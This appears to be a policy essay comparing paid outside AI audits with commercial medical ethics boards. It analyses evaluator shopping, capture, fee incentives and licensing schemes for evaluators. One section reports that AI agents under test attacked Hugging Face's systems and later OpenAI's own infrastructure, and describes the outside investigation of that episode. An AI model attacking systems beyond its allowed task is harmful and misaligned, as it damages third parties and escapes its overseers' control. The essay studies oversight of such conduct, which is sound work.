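# Evaluator shopping and capture in paid third-party AI audits

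## How paid outside review works in medical research and in AI

In third-party AI evaluation, an outside organisation examines an AI developer's models or safety practices. These evaluators include non-profit research groups and consulting firms. The developer usually decides which evaluator to invite and what the evaluator may see. The developer often has a say in what is published afterwards, and may also pay for the work.

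Medical research has used a similar system of paid outside review for decades. An institutional review board, or ethics board, must approve most studies on human subjects before they start. Some of these boards are businesses that depend on fees from the companies whose studies they review. In both fields, a reviewer who needs the client's money or goodwill may be slow to say no, and a client with a choice of reviewers may pick the one least likely to object. Ethics boards have faced these risks for much longer, and AI policy can learn from their record.

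### What an ethics board does

In the United States, researchers must apply to an ethics board before starting a study on people if the federal health department supports the research, or if the study involves a drug, device or other product that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. The rule doesn't cover some work, such as anonymous surveys or privately funded tests of a new surgical technique. According to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a survey of the system by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, a board has at least five members of varied backgrounds, who may not review studies in which they have a conflicting interest.

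The board reads the protocol, the study's written plan, and supporting documents such as the consent form. It checks whether the plan keeps the risks to subjects low, whether subjects will know enough to decide for themselves, and whether researchers will choose subjects fairly rather than because they are easy to reach or manipulate. It then approves the study, requires changes or rejects it. A majority of the members, including at least one non-scientist, must meet to review trials of experimental drugs and any study that poses more than minimal risk. One experienced member can review certain low-risk studies alone.

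Most ethics boards belong to a university or a hospital. Their members are largely volunteers, such as professors, physicians and hospital employees, who review studies alongside other work. A commercial board operates as a business, and the study's sponsor (the company or body funding it) or the clinic running it pays for the review. Commercial boards tend to meet weekly or more often, pay their members and employ more staff. GAO counts them among the "independent" boards, a category that can also include non-profit ones. Independent boards made up 2 percent of the roughly 2,300 boards on the federal register in 2021, yet they reviewed 48 percent of the drug research in FDA data for that year. The pandemic had slowed hospital and university research, which may have inflated the 48 percent figure. Two companies, WCG and Advarra, handled about 92 percent of the drug research that independent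 boards reviewed.

Hospital and commercial review boards both have financial conflicts of interest. A university earns money from the research its board reviews, and it may hold investments in the sponsor. A commercial board earns money from the review itself, and its parent company may sell the same sponsor advice on trial design. Some commercial boards forbid members to own shares in the company that runs the board and keep its sales staff out of meetings. Some universities and hospitals bar officials who raise research money from sitting on the board. These rules separate individual members from the money, but the organisation still depends on it.

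Suppose a drug company wants to test a new heart medicine at thirty clinics. It could send the protocol to each clinic's own review board, but more likely it picks one board to act for all the sites, and each clinic that accepts the arrangement signs an agreement dividing the duties. If the company picks a commercial board, it submits the protocol and consent form, and the board bills it for the review. The fee is ordinarily due whatever the board decides.

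The board meets, finds that the consent form plays down a risk of bleeding, and asks for new wording. The company rewrites the form, the board approves, and the clinics begin to enrol patients. In GAO's small sample, commercial boards reported about a week from submission to first review. Two of them reported about three weeks to final approval, compared with about eighteen weeks at two boards with a parent institution. A company with a drug waiting therefore has a good reason to choose a commercial board even if it has no interest in leniency. After approval, the board must review the study again at least once a year while it runs, and the researchers must report changes before they make them.

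### What an AI evaluator does

No single procedure of this sort exists for AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between evaluating, verifying and auditing frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. In its usage, evaluation measures or describes the properties of an AI system or of the organisation behind it. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true. An audit systematically examines an organisation's records, technology and claims, and can involve both evaluation and verification.

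In the most familiar kind of work, an evaluator gets access to a model, sometimes before its release, and tests what it can do (such as carry out a cyberattack) or what it tends to do (such as deceive its users). Most evaluators can only send requests and read the answers, as a paying customer would. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, describes a two-stage process inside its member firms, which first assess a model's dangerous capabilities and then the safeguards against them. It says outside assessments "complement and support" the internal ones. METR, a non-profit evaluator, keeps a running list of its work, *Updates*, which includes pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

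An audit of a developer's practices starts from the developer's own documents. Frontier developers publish safety frameworks, which name the capabilities they regard as dangerous and the precautions they promise to take when a model approaches them. Anthropic also issues risk reports, in which it argues that the risk from its models is low, and an evaluator can check that argument. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report about AI speeding up AI research. It judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a survey with a small sample and coarse questions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agreed that catastrophic risk had been low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning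 threshold.

A medical study cannot begin without an ethics board's approval. Where AI evaluation is voluntary, a developer may release a model despite an unfavourable review, which has no force beyond the attention it attracts. The developer therefore has less at stake in any single verdict, and it can also stop inviting an evaluator it dislikes.

The remaining kind of work is incident investigation, in which outsiders try to establish what an AI system did and why. The terms of one such investigation are public in unusual detail.

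### One engagement, from contract to report

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the episode. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed.

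The parties' agreement of 29 July listed seven questions, six of them close to questions METR had already proposed for investigations of this type. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI also set the period to be covered, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded similar conduct by agents in training since May and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. The agreement also left out the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, internal inquiry and planned repairs. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, which it estimated was worth about $400,000.

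Two METR employees and one from Redwood then worked in OpenAI's offices on a visit planned for two days. They began with about 285 records of agent activity that OpenAI had selected. They could ask for more data, and they interviewed nine researchers, but they could not search the company's systems themselves or question the main model involved. After they raised questions in their first report about how OpenAI had assembled the records, OpenAI invited them back. It invited them again after they noted gaps in a second report. By the end they had spent six days on site and had about 1,300 records, which they believed covered the great majority of the relevant activity.

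METR was free to describe the broad scope and terms of the engagement. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information, and it limited verbatim quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR's private report had more than a hundred. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR corrected factual errors and changed the emphasis and tone. The public report appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own account, which METR had not seen in advance.

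On this evidence, OpenAI was cooperative and the extra visits improved the report, but OpenAI could have refused any of these improvements.

### Evaluator shopping and capture

Evaluator shopping means choosing, replacing or re-approaching reviewers to get a favourable verdict. Capture occurs when a reviewer gradually aligns with the interests of the party it reviews because it depends on that party. The two work through different mechanisms, so a remedy for one may not address the other, although people often group both under "conflict of interest".

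Shopping for a reviewer can succeed even when every reviewer is honest. Suppose five ethics boards would each independently approve a certain doubtful study one time in five. A sponsor who may ask only one board has a 20 percent chance of approval. A sponsor who may keep asking until one agrees has a chance of 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent, without any board relaxing its standards. The gain would be smaller in practice because real boards apply the same rules and will often agree with one another, but a sponsor who already knows which board is lenient needs to ask only once.

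Capture comes from dependence on one client and can happen without a rival reviewer. A reviewer paid a flat fee can expect to gain (*p* − *q*) × *V* from giving a favourable verdict, where *V* is the value of the client's future business, *p* is the chance that the client returns after a favourable verdict, and *q* is the chance that it returns after an unfavourable one. The flat fee doesn't affect this gain because the reviewer collects it either way. A contingent fee, meaning one whose payment or size depends on the verdict, adds a bonus *B*, which raises the gain to *B* + (*p* − *q*) × *V*. Banning contingent fees removes *B* but leaves (*p* − *q*) × *V*. That amount is small for a reviewer with hundreds of modest clients and large for one with three big clients. An evaluator that works with a handful of frontier developers is closer to the second case.

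*V* does not have to be money either. Brundage and colleagues note that AI evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access, and only sometimes for funding. METR, which was unpaid in the Hugging Face case, writes that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that concern about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. It stands by its substantive conclusions. METR's admission is evidence of pressure but not of capture, and the critical review of Anthropic's February report suggests that an evaluator under such pressure can still report unfavourable findings.

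Shopping and capture can each occur without the other. A sponsor that picks the most permissive of many honest boards is shopping, but no board has been captured. A hospital board may go easy on studies that bring its hospital income even when researchers have no other board to shop for. The two problems can also reinforce each other. A client that can go elsewhere is less likely to return after a refusal, so *q* in the formula falls and the pressure on the reviewer rises.

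### Four questions to ask of any scheme

Schemes for outside review differ in many details, but most of what matters for shopping and capture comes down to four questions:

1. Who selects the reviewer?
2. Who pays?
3. Who controls access and publication?
4. Who checks the reviewer?

Evaluator shopping happens during selection, which includes choosing what to examine. A developer that sets the questions and the dates can influence the outcome without choosing a pliant evaluator. Stated criteria offer limited protection if the developer also decides who meets them, as Anthropic does. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sensibly asks for expertise and independence, including that evaluators hold no equity in the company under review.

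The question about payment covers the invoiced fee, free computing, other services the reviewer sells to the same client, and the prospect of the next contract. It also matters how much of the reviewer's income comes from one source and whether any of it depends on the verdict.

Control of access and publication is rarely a separate problem for ethics boards, because a board can refuse a study whose paperwork is incomplete. In AI, it may matter more than the fee, and the terms can change within weeks. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR in October 2026, was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but METR published the review without redactions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that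 in the same month Anthropic brought six METR employees into its offices and gave them company equipment and the use of internal tools, with access close to an employee's. The October reviewers had started before this arrangement and did not have that access.

METR had far wider access than before, but under different publication terms. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing material. METR shared its broadest conclusions about risk freely. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions, saying it could help competitors, so readers had to take more of the assessment on trust.

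Someone can check a reviewer's procedures, as federal inspectors do when they visit an ethics board, or check its verdicts. To check verdicts, they can submit a case whose right answer is known, as GAO did in 2009 when it sent boards a fictitious medical device, or do a back-check, which is a second, independent measurement of the same thing. Both methods are difficult when the evidence is secret. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a policy under which only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This protects the developer's secrets but leaves few people able to notice a mistake. METR's staff contributed to AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Brundage and colleagues want a separate body to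 audit the auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation, and the AI audit laws of 2026 give governments a role too.

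## The case for letting developers choose and pay licensed evaluators

Some reformers would let AI developers keep choosing and paying their evaluators. To control the risks, they would ban contingent fees and have a public body license evaluators, with the power to withdraw a licence. They expect this system to provide more expertise and faster work than a government agency could. Defenders of commercial ethics boards made much the same argument twenty years ago, and several AI laws and proposals now build on similar ideas.

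### Emanuel's defence of commercial ethics boards

*Should Society Allow Research Ethics Boards to Be Run As For-Profit Enterprises?* (Emanuel, Lemmens and Elliott, 2006) is a debate published in PLoS Medicine. In it, Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, argued that profit status is a tax category and reveals little about how well a board works. He said critics should instead judge the quality of a board's reviews by whether the risks it accepts are reasonable, whether subjects can understand the consent forms it approves, and whether it monitors for harm during a study.

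His main argument was that commercial boards might go easy on clients to win business, but hospital boards have conflicts of interest too. Their members judge the work of colleagues, and many see board service as an unpaid burden, which doesn't encourage careful reading. The hospital gains money, prestige and access to new drugs from the studies its board approves. Many hospital boards had also begun charging drug companies for reviews, at rates similar to those of commercial boards. Lemmens and Elliott (2006), his opponents in the debate, answered in *Research Ethics Boards* that the conflicts of academic boards do not remove those of commercial boards.

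Emanuel also appealed to the regulatory record. The federal Office for Human Research Protections had suspended research at Johns Hopkins, Duke and several other academic medical centres. Subjects had died unexpectedly in studies at Johns Hopkins, Rochester, Pennsylvania and Case Western Reserve. All of these were non-profit institutions. The FDA had sent hundreds of warning letters to boards at non-profit institutions and only one to a commercial board. Four of the first eight organisations to earn full accreditation were commercial boards, and at least 26 academic institutions sent some or all of their reviews to commercial boards.

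This is weak evidence that commercial boards were better. Hospital boards greatly outnumbered commercial ones, so they would have received most of the warnings even if both kinds performed equally well. Emanuel emphasized that the federal office had never suspended a commercial board. But in *Research Ethics Boards*, a letter to the journal, Shamoo and Woeckner (2006) pointed out that the office regulates institutions rather than boards and had never suspended a non-profit board either. Emanuel acknowledged that nobody had a validated measure of a board's quality or had compared the two kinds directly. The record does count against the assumption that a board without a profit motive will be careful.

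Emanuel wrongly claimed that the federal office had asked the Western Institutional Review Board, a prominent commercial board, to re-review studies and overhaul procedures at academic centres whose research the office had suspended. He took this as a vote of confidence from regulators. When Shamoo and Woeckner asked the office's director, Bernard Schwetz, about the claim, he replied that the office had never asked Western to do this for any institution and would not endorse a board in such a way.

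Emanuel (2006) conceded the error in a published reply, *Research Ethics Boards*, writing "I stand corrected." He maintained that the office could still give suspended institutions information about commercial boards, and presumably would not mention any whose work it doubted. He added that Johns Hopkins, Rochester and Colorado had consulted Western after their suspensions. These consultations suggest that the suspended centres thought Western competent, but they are not evidence of what the regulators thought. The centres were also customers who badly wanted their research to restart.

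Commercial boards also defended how they handled money. Lestou, Ondrusek and Blajchman (2006), in *Research Ethics Boards*, wrote on behalf of a Canadian commercial board whose owners could not sit on it or vote. Its members were outside consultants paid for their time on a study, so they earned no more for approving it. Bowen (2006), in *Research Ethics Boards*, described a similar separation at Western, where staff respected disapprovals as much as approvals and never pressed the board to change a decision. Both letters came from businesses under criticism, and neither offered outside evidence.

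According to Bowen's letter, about a third of Western's work came from more than 400 companies, contract research organisations and foundations. On average, each supplied less than a tenth of one percent of the board's work. Some must have been much larger than average, but Western could have afforded to lose most of them. Having many small clients protects a board better than a rule that keeps its owners out of the meeting, because the owners still hire the members and want the business to survive.

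Emanuel defended commercial boards as no worse than the hospital boards that society already trusted, but he did not think it was ideal for sponsors to choose their own boards. He and two colleagues had proposed regional ethics organisations, which he expected to eliminate conflicts between reviewers and researchers.

In AI, the nearest equivalent to a hospital board is the developer's own safety team, whose members work for the company and may own shares in it. An outside evaluator is probably more independent than that team even if the developer pays for the evaluation, which is a good reason to prefer paid evaluation to none. But Emanuel's comparison does not show whether the developer or a public body should choose the evaluator.

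### Why competition might work for AI

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, applied a fuller version of this approach to AI in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would set an outcome, such as a limit on some kind of risk, and license private regulators whose methods could achieve it. Developers would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, but could choose which. The government would supervise the regulators rather than write detailed technical rules for every AI system.

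The policy analyst Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A developer certified by a licensed private body would gain protection from lawsuits over harm caused by people who misuse its models. The body would audit the developer regularly, and the government could revoke the body's licence if it ignored violations. The non-profit Fathom has promoted a model law built around independent verification organizations (IVOs), American lawmakers' current term for private evaluators that the government has licensed or designated.

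The case for competition is partly practical. Few civil servants know how to test a frontier model, and agencies struggle to match what AI companies pay the people who do, but a private evaluator can charge enough to hire them. Testing methods also go out of date quickly. A firm that finds a cheaper or more revealing test can adopt it and win clients, whereas an agency may first have to change its rules. A developer that can switch evaluators doesn't have to put up with a slow or incompetent one. Delay was a problem in medical research, and speed helped commercial ethics boards win clients.

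Developers who can choose their evaluator may pick a lenient one rather than a good one. Supporters of licensing answer that a lenient evaluator risks losing its licence. Suppose the licence is worth *L* to the evaluator, and *d* is the chance that the licensing body detects a lenient verdict and withdraws the licence. An evaluator that cared only about money would then stay honest if *d* × *L* were greater than (*p* − *q*) × *V*, the future business it could expect to lose by giving an unfavourable verdict.

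Suppose that each client represents $10 million of future business and is 60 percentage points less likely to return after an unfavourable verdict. Such a verdict costs the evaluator $6 million on average. An evaluator with a hundred such clients would lose about $1 billion of business along with its licence, so the licensing body needs to catch only a little over 0.6 percent of lenient verdicts to make leniency unprofitable. An evaluator with three such clients would lose only $30 million, so the licensing body would have to catch more than one lenient verdict in five.

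Licensing can therefore work in principle, but where evaluators have only a few clients, as in frontier AI, it needs a public body that checks verdicts often and can recognise a lenient one. This is a problem for the theory, since the government's lack of expertise was the main reason to rely on private evaluators. Supporters could reply that checking an evaluation takes less expertise than doing one. A licensing body could, for instance, have two evaluators examine the same model and investigate when they disagree. It would still need enough skilled staff to work out which of them was right.

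Reputation could raise *L*, but only if somebody other than the developer acts on it. Insurers, business customers and courts might discount a certificate from a firm known for leniency. Under Ball's scheme, developers would also have some reason to want a credible certificate, because their legal protection would depend on it. If no outsider cares about the evaluator's quality, a reputation for leniency will attract clients.

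A licensing law could also make evaluators less dependent on developers' goodwill. If the law gave licensed evaluators a right of access, a developer could no longer punish a critical report by denying access, although it could still hire another evaluator next time.

### Laws, bills and pledges that follow the model

California enacted a version of this model when the governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Under the signed text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), the state's Government Operations Agency will grant IVO status to AI auditors with proven expertise in assessing risk. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria and the procedures for suspending or ending that status. Working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will advise it.

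The law does not require developers to hire an IVO or undergo an audit, and it gives them little reward for doing so. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive, which is much weaker protection than Ball proposed. Demand for California's IVOs will therefore have to come mostly from customers, insurers or other governments. The same legislature has considered AB 1405, which concerns a public registry of AI auditors, and Connecticut has taken up the idea as a pilot.

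Illinois's SB 315 goes further and would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year, starting in 2028. It also sets rules on the auditor's access and on publication of the results. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the House passed the bill 110–0 on 27 May 2026, and it had cleared both chambers by 29 May. Its effective date is 1 January 2027.

The most detailed version is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Representative Jay Obernolte put forward in July. A "large" frontier developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would need a yearly outside audit of whether it follows its own safety framework. A "very large" one, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending, would also have to retain a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework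 itself is good enough and report at least every six months.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models commit to having qualified, independent outside evaluators test those models, in addition to their own tests. The company appoints the evaluators. It may go without them if the model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe, or if it searches for suitable evaluators and finds none.

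The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a pledge and creates no legal duties. President Trump and executives from six companies signed it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: safeguards inside the company, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

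In early December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. They also aim for the independent board committee to meet by the end of January. They set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

The table compares the California law, the two kinds of review in the FRONTIER bill, and the White House accord.

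| Scheme | Status | Who needs a review | Who selects and pays | What it bars | What a lenient evaluator risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026; rules due by January 2028 | Nobody | The developer selects and may pay market rates | Contingent fees; control by the developer | Suspension or loss of its designation |
| FRONTIER bill: compliance audit | House bill, July 2026 | Large frontier developers, every year | The developer selects and may pay | Contingent fees; a financial interest on either side | The auditor has no licence to lose |
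| FRONTIER bill: licensed IVO | House bill, July 2026 | Very large frontier developers, at least every six months | The developer selects; regulations would govern conflicts over payment | Conflicts of interest, under rules still to come; knowing misrepresentation | Loss of its licence |
| White House accord | Voluntary; auditors to be hired by 31 December 2026 | The six signatories | The developer selects and hires | No specific conflicts | No specific penalty |

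### What the payment rules leave open

The California law bans contingent fees, the crudest kind of bribe, and the FRONTIER bill does the same for its compliance audit. GovBuddy's text of SB 813 also limits fees to "reasonable market rates", which should make it harder to disguise a bonus as a generous flat fee. An IVO must also be independent of the company it assesses in its operations and management.

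California's law regulates financial dependence more loosely. The state's agency must consider whether an IVO manages its conflicts and keeps financial relationships from affecting its judgement, but the law doesn't limit how much of an IVO's income can come from one developer. An evaluator with a single client could comply with the ban on contingent fees and still depend too heavily on that client to risk an unfavourable verdict.

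The U.S. House of Representatives bill comes closer to addressing this, but leaves the details to the Commerce Department's Under Secretary for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write rules that include reporting on IVOs' funding sources and revenue. Those reports could expose an evaluator that depends financially on one client. The explicit ban on contingent fees appears only in the provisions on compliance audits, so the rules would have to extend it to IVOs, whose judgements matter more.

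An applicant for an IVO licence would also have to demonstrate "independence from the artificial intelligence industry". This standard is hard to apply to a firm whose main customers would be very large AI developers. The official could read it as banning shareholdings and management ties, or go further and limit the share of revenue from any one client. A strict reading might leave too few eligible evaluators, since most people with the right skills have worked for or with AI companies.

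The White House accord has none of these rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that it doesn't define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour, and an evaluator could even review controls it had helped to design. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the criticism is fair. Licensing was supposed to make it safe for developers to choose their evaluators, but the accord lets them choose unlicensed ones.

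### How a regulator would catch a lenient evaluator

California's agency can end an IVO's designation for misrepresentations in audit reports, conflicts that impair independence, or conduct that casts doubt on its integrity or competence, but the agency may have trouble detecting these problems. Each IVO must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its standards and methods, and on changes in its governance and funding. The report need not include its verdicts on particular developers. Unless the agency asks for more when it writes its procedures, it will depend on complaints, leaks or visible failures to learn that an evaluator has been lenient.

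The federal bill would give the regulator much more information. An IVO would send each assessment report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not hide an unfavourable one. The report would have to describe any significant limits on what the IVO could see. If new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have seven days to report that. The developer would have to publish a redacted copy of the report, and the Under Secretary could review redactions that seemed too broad.

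The rules for revoking licences would also encourage evaluators to be candid. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if a model it had verified turned out not to meet the required level of safety, unless the IVO showed that it had identified the problem and recommended adequate repairs that the developer failed to make. Documenting problems could therefore protect an evaluator's licence, whereas under a voluntary arrangement it might only lose the evaluator a client.

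This threat works only if the government can tell that a model has failed the standard. The bill requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, which the bill defines by thresholds such as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people in one incident. Two honest experts comparing benefits with a small chance of disaster could reach opposite conclusions. A lenient evaluator could therefore defend most verdicts as professional judgement, at least until something went wrong.

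For this reason, the most valuable tool in the bill may be the power to order extra assessments. At any time, the Under Secretary could require a developer to obtain another assessment, or a licensed IVO to prepare one, to reproduce or validate earlier findings. If these back-checks regularly found problems that the first evaluator had missed, the regulator would have evidence of leniency without waiting for a disaster. But the bill doesn't require any back-checks or guarantee that somebody other than the developer would choose the second evaluator. A check by another firm seeking the same client's business would be worth less.

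The bill also weakens the discipline that lawsuits could impose on evaluators. Victims of a catastrophe involving a model that a licensed IVO had assessed could sue the IVO only for death or serious physical injury caused by its wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. There is a reasonable argument for this protection, since few firms could survive a claim for a billion-dollar disaster, and without it the only applicants might be firms with little to lose. But a careless evaluator would then mainly risk losing its licence, because the fines in the bill's section on independent verification fall on developers.

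GAO would give Congress a broader check on the market by reporting every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity, any threats to their independence and the barriers facing new firms. The report could show that one developer supplied most of an evaluator's income, or that two firms had taken over the market, but it would be less useful for catching a single bad verdict.

### Switching evaluators

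Neither the California law nor the audit and verification provisions of the U.S. House of Representatives bill require developers to rotate evaluators, so a developer could keep the same one for as long as both were content. Neither text has a public body assign the evaluator. The White House accord, as Mascellino describes it, calls for an independent auditor but also doesn't require rotation or assignment by a public body.

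The developer would also be free to leave its evaluator. Under the California law, it could commission confidential audits from several IVOs and publicise only the most favourable. The law's reporting duties would not reveal the others, because IVOs have to report relevant changes in their funding but not every company they have assessed and what they concluded.

The federal bill would make this harder, because the government would have a copy of any unfavourable report an IVO had submitted, and each later filing would name the IVO responsible. An official who saw a developer change evaluators after a bad report could ask why, or order another assessment. But a developer could still interview five IVOs before retaining any of them, learn how strictly each would apply the standard, and hire the one it liked best. The bill's provisions on IVOs would not require it to disclose those conversations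 or explain why it had dropped a previous evaluator.

Supporters of a regulated market can reply that licensing limits which evaluators a developer can choose. Under the federal bill, each IVO would need approval for its tests and measures, so the regulator could reject firms with weak methods. But Hadfield and Clark want private regulators to compete by developing different methods, and developers need those differences to shop. If every IVO had to use nearly identical tests, developers would gain little from shopping, but competition would also produce less innovation.

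Disclosure would be a modest way to limit the problem while preserving client choice. California's agency could require IVOs to report every engagement, including those that ended early, as a condition of designation. The Under Secretary could add a similar requirement to the federal conflict-of-interest rules. Both texts give officials enough discretion to do this but don't require it.

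## The case for taking choice and payment away from the developer

Critics of client-paid review argue that even an honest reviewer is badly placed to judge clients whose fees it depends on, and that licences and payment rules don't change this. They want someone other than the client to choose the reviewer, pay it, or both. The argument developed in medical research around 2000, and opponents of the new AI audit schemes now make it in much the same terms.

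### A conflict built into the arrangement

The legal scholar Trudo Lemmens and the bioethicist Benjamin Freedman put the argument in legal terms in *Ethics Review for Sale?* (2000). They compared commercial ethics boards with administrative tribunals, which rule on matters such as permits and benefit claims, and applied the law on bias that binds those tribunals. Under that law, a tribunal member with a financial stake in a case has to step aside, and nobody needs to prove that the stake changed the ruling. A board held to the same rule could not defend itself by pointing to a good record. Lemmens and Freedman concluded that, by this test, private review tends to breach a core principle of procedural justice.

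In an editor's note on the article, Gray (2000) recalled that ethics boards were invented to bring in a party with no stake in the research. Earlier that year, the US health secretary had moved the federal office overseeing the boards from the National Institutes of Health, whose mission is research, to the secretary's own office. Concern about a real or apparent conflict of interest was sufficient reason for the move.

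Lemmens and the bioethicist Carl Elliott made the commercial part of the case in the 2006 debate with Emanuel. Sponsors hire contract research firms to run trials quickly, and any delay by an ethics board reduces the sponsor's profit. If a board asks for too many changes, Lemmens and Elliott wrote, these firms "can simply go to the one next door." The firms had many boards to choose from because neither the United States nor Canada seriously restricted who could set one up. Anyone who could bring together five suitable people could compete for business.

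Defenders of the market replied that sponsors should want strict review because it prevents lawsuits. Elliott and Lemmens answered in Slate (*Ethics for Sale*, 2005) that lawsuits were still fairly rare and that drug companies could treat them as a manageable cost of doing business. They added in the debate that most cases settled out of court with sealed records, and that the sums were small compared with the profit from getting a drug to market sooner.

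In one of their examples, the wife of a vice president at SFBC International, a large testing company, owned a board that approved some of its trials. In another, the owner of a Houston clinic founded the board that oversaw the clinic's research, and his business partner and his lawyer were members. A homeless veteran who entered a drug study at the clinic in good health died 22 days later. But in both cases the board belonged to somebody close to the research business, which is a much worse arrangement than an outside board with many clients. Emanuel objected, fairly, that a few anecdotes were weak evidence about the major commercial boards.

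One allegation more closely matched the mechanism the critics had in mind. Citing Bloomberg Markets, they wrote that Western, the largest commercial board, had once reversed a decision under pressure from a sponsor, using a panel made up mostly of alternate members. Bowen denied that the board ever came under such pressure. One disputed incident doesn't show how often boards reversed decisions because of sponsor pressure.

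Lemmens and Elliott argued that it is rarely possible to know whether money has swayed a board member, and that conflict-of-interest rules exist for exactly that reason. In their published reply to letters, they said that independent proof that two commercial boards performed well would not undermine their argument. Their position makes more sense as a view about the burden of proof when bad verdicts are hard to spot than as a refusal to be tested. Lemmens had surveyed commercial boards in 1997 and found that much information stayed behind "a veil of corporate secrecy." For *Institutional Review Boards: The Emergence of Independent Boards* (1998), the US health department's inspector general interviewed officials from eleven independent boards and still had no basis for judging how well the boards performed.

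### Why a flat fee does not remove the pressure

A flat fee is due whatever the verdict, so the pressure on a reviewer comes from the prospect of the client's next study. The licensing argument rests on comparing the value of that future business with the value of a licence. Critics make the same comparison, but with a broader view of what a reviewer stands to lose.

Let *V* again be the value of future fees from the client, and let *r* be the chance that the reviewer loses the client after an adverse report, assuming it would keep the client after a favourable one. Let *d* be the chance that leniency is discovered, and *L* the value of everything the reviewer would then lose, including other clients, damages and any licence. Leniency is profitable whenever *rV* is greater than *dL*.

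A hypothetical evaluator has a client worth $10 million in future fees and a 50 percent chance of losing that client if it issues an adverse report. If it is lenient instead, it has a 5 percent chance of being exposed, which would cost it $60 million. Honesty therefore costs the evaluator $5 million on average (0.5 × $10 million) and leniency costs it $3 million (0.05 × $60 million), so leniency is cheaper by $2 million. If the chance of exposure doubles to 10 percent, the expected cost of leniency rises to $6 million and honesty is cheaper by $1 million. The two cost the same when the chance of exposure is about 8.3 percent.

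The regulator could also make honesty more profitable with the chance of exposure still at 5 percent, either by raising the loss on exposure above $100 million or by cutting *r*, the chance of losing the client, below 30 percent. But a firm worth $60 million can't lose much more than that, which limits the first option. Taking the choice of evaluator away from the client cuts *r* directly. If the client can't withdraw future work, *r* is zero and leniency earns the evaluator nothing, even if there is no chance of exposure.

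Nobody has measured *r* for ethics boards or AI evaluators, so the invented figure of one half is only an illustration. Schreiner told STAT that boards that turn down a study are "unlikely to get repeat business" (*In clinical trials, for-profit review boards are taking over for hospitals*, 2016). Bowen's statement that Western respected its own refusals suggests less fear of losing business.

Evaluators can also be slightly lenient without writing anything false, for example by moving a worrying result to an appendix or calling a weakness "minor". Such leniency is much less likely to be exposed than a fabricated result, so evaluators may be most tempted to make small distortions. Several small concessions could still turn a doubtful report into a reassuring one.

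### What the model leaves out

The model's biggest omission is professional norms. Its reviewer cares only about money, while many real reviewers would refuse to slant a report even if they were certain not to be caught. Norms can also change how people behave after disclosing a conflict of interest. The National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023) describes several studies of this by the researcher Sunita Sah. Disclosure made advice more biased in financial settings, where people expect advisers to put themselves first, but reduced bias in medical settings, where the norm is to put the patient first.

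AI evaluation doesn't yet have a norm as settled as medicine's. Its practitioners come from universities, consulting firms and AI companies, and may bring different expectations. A rule that only requires evaluators to disclose who pays them could therefore help or do harm.

Good norms may not survive competition. If clients keep leaving strict reviewers, the lenient ones will end up with most of the work, even if no reviewer's standards change. A reviewer who has persuaded himself that a client is safe isn't weighing the risk of exposure, so he won't respond when a regulator increases it.

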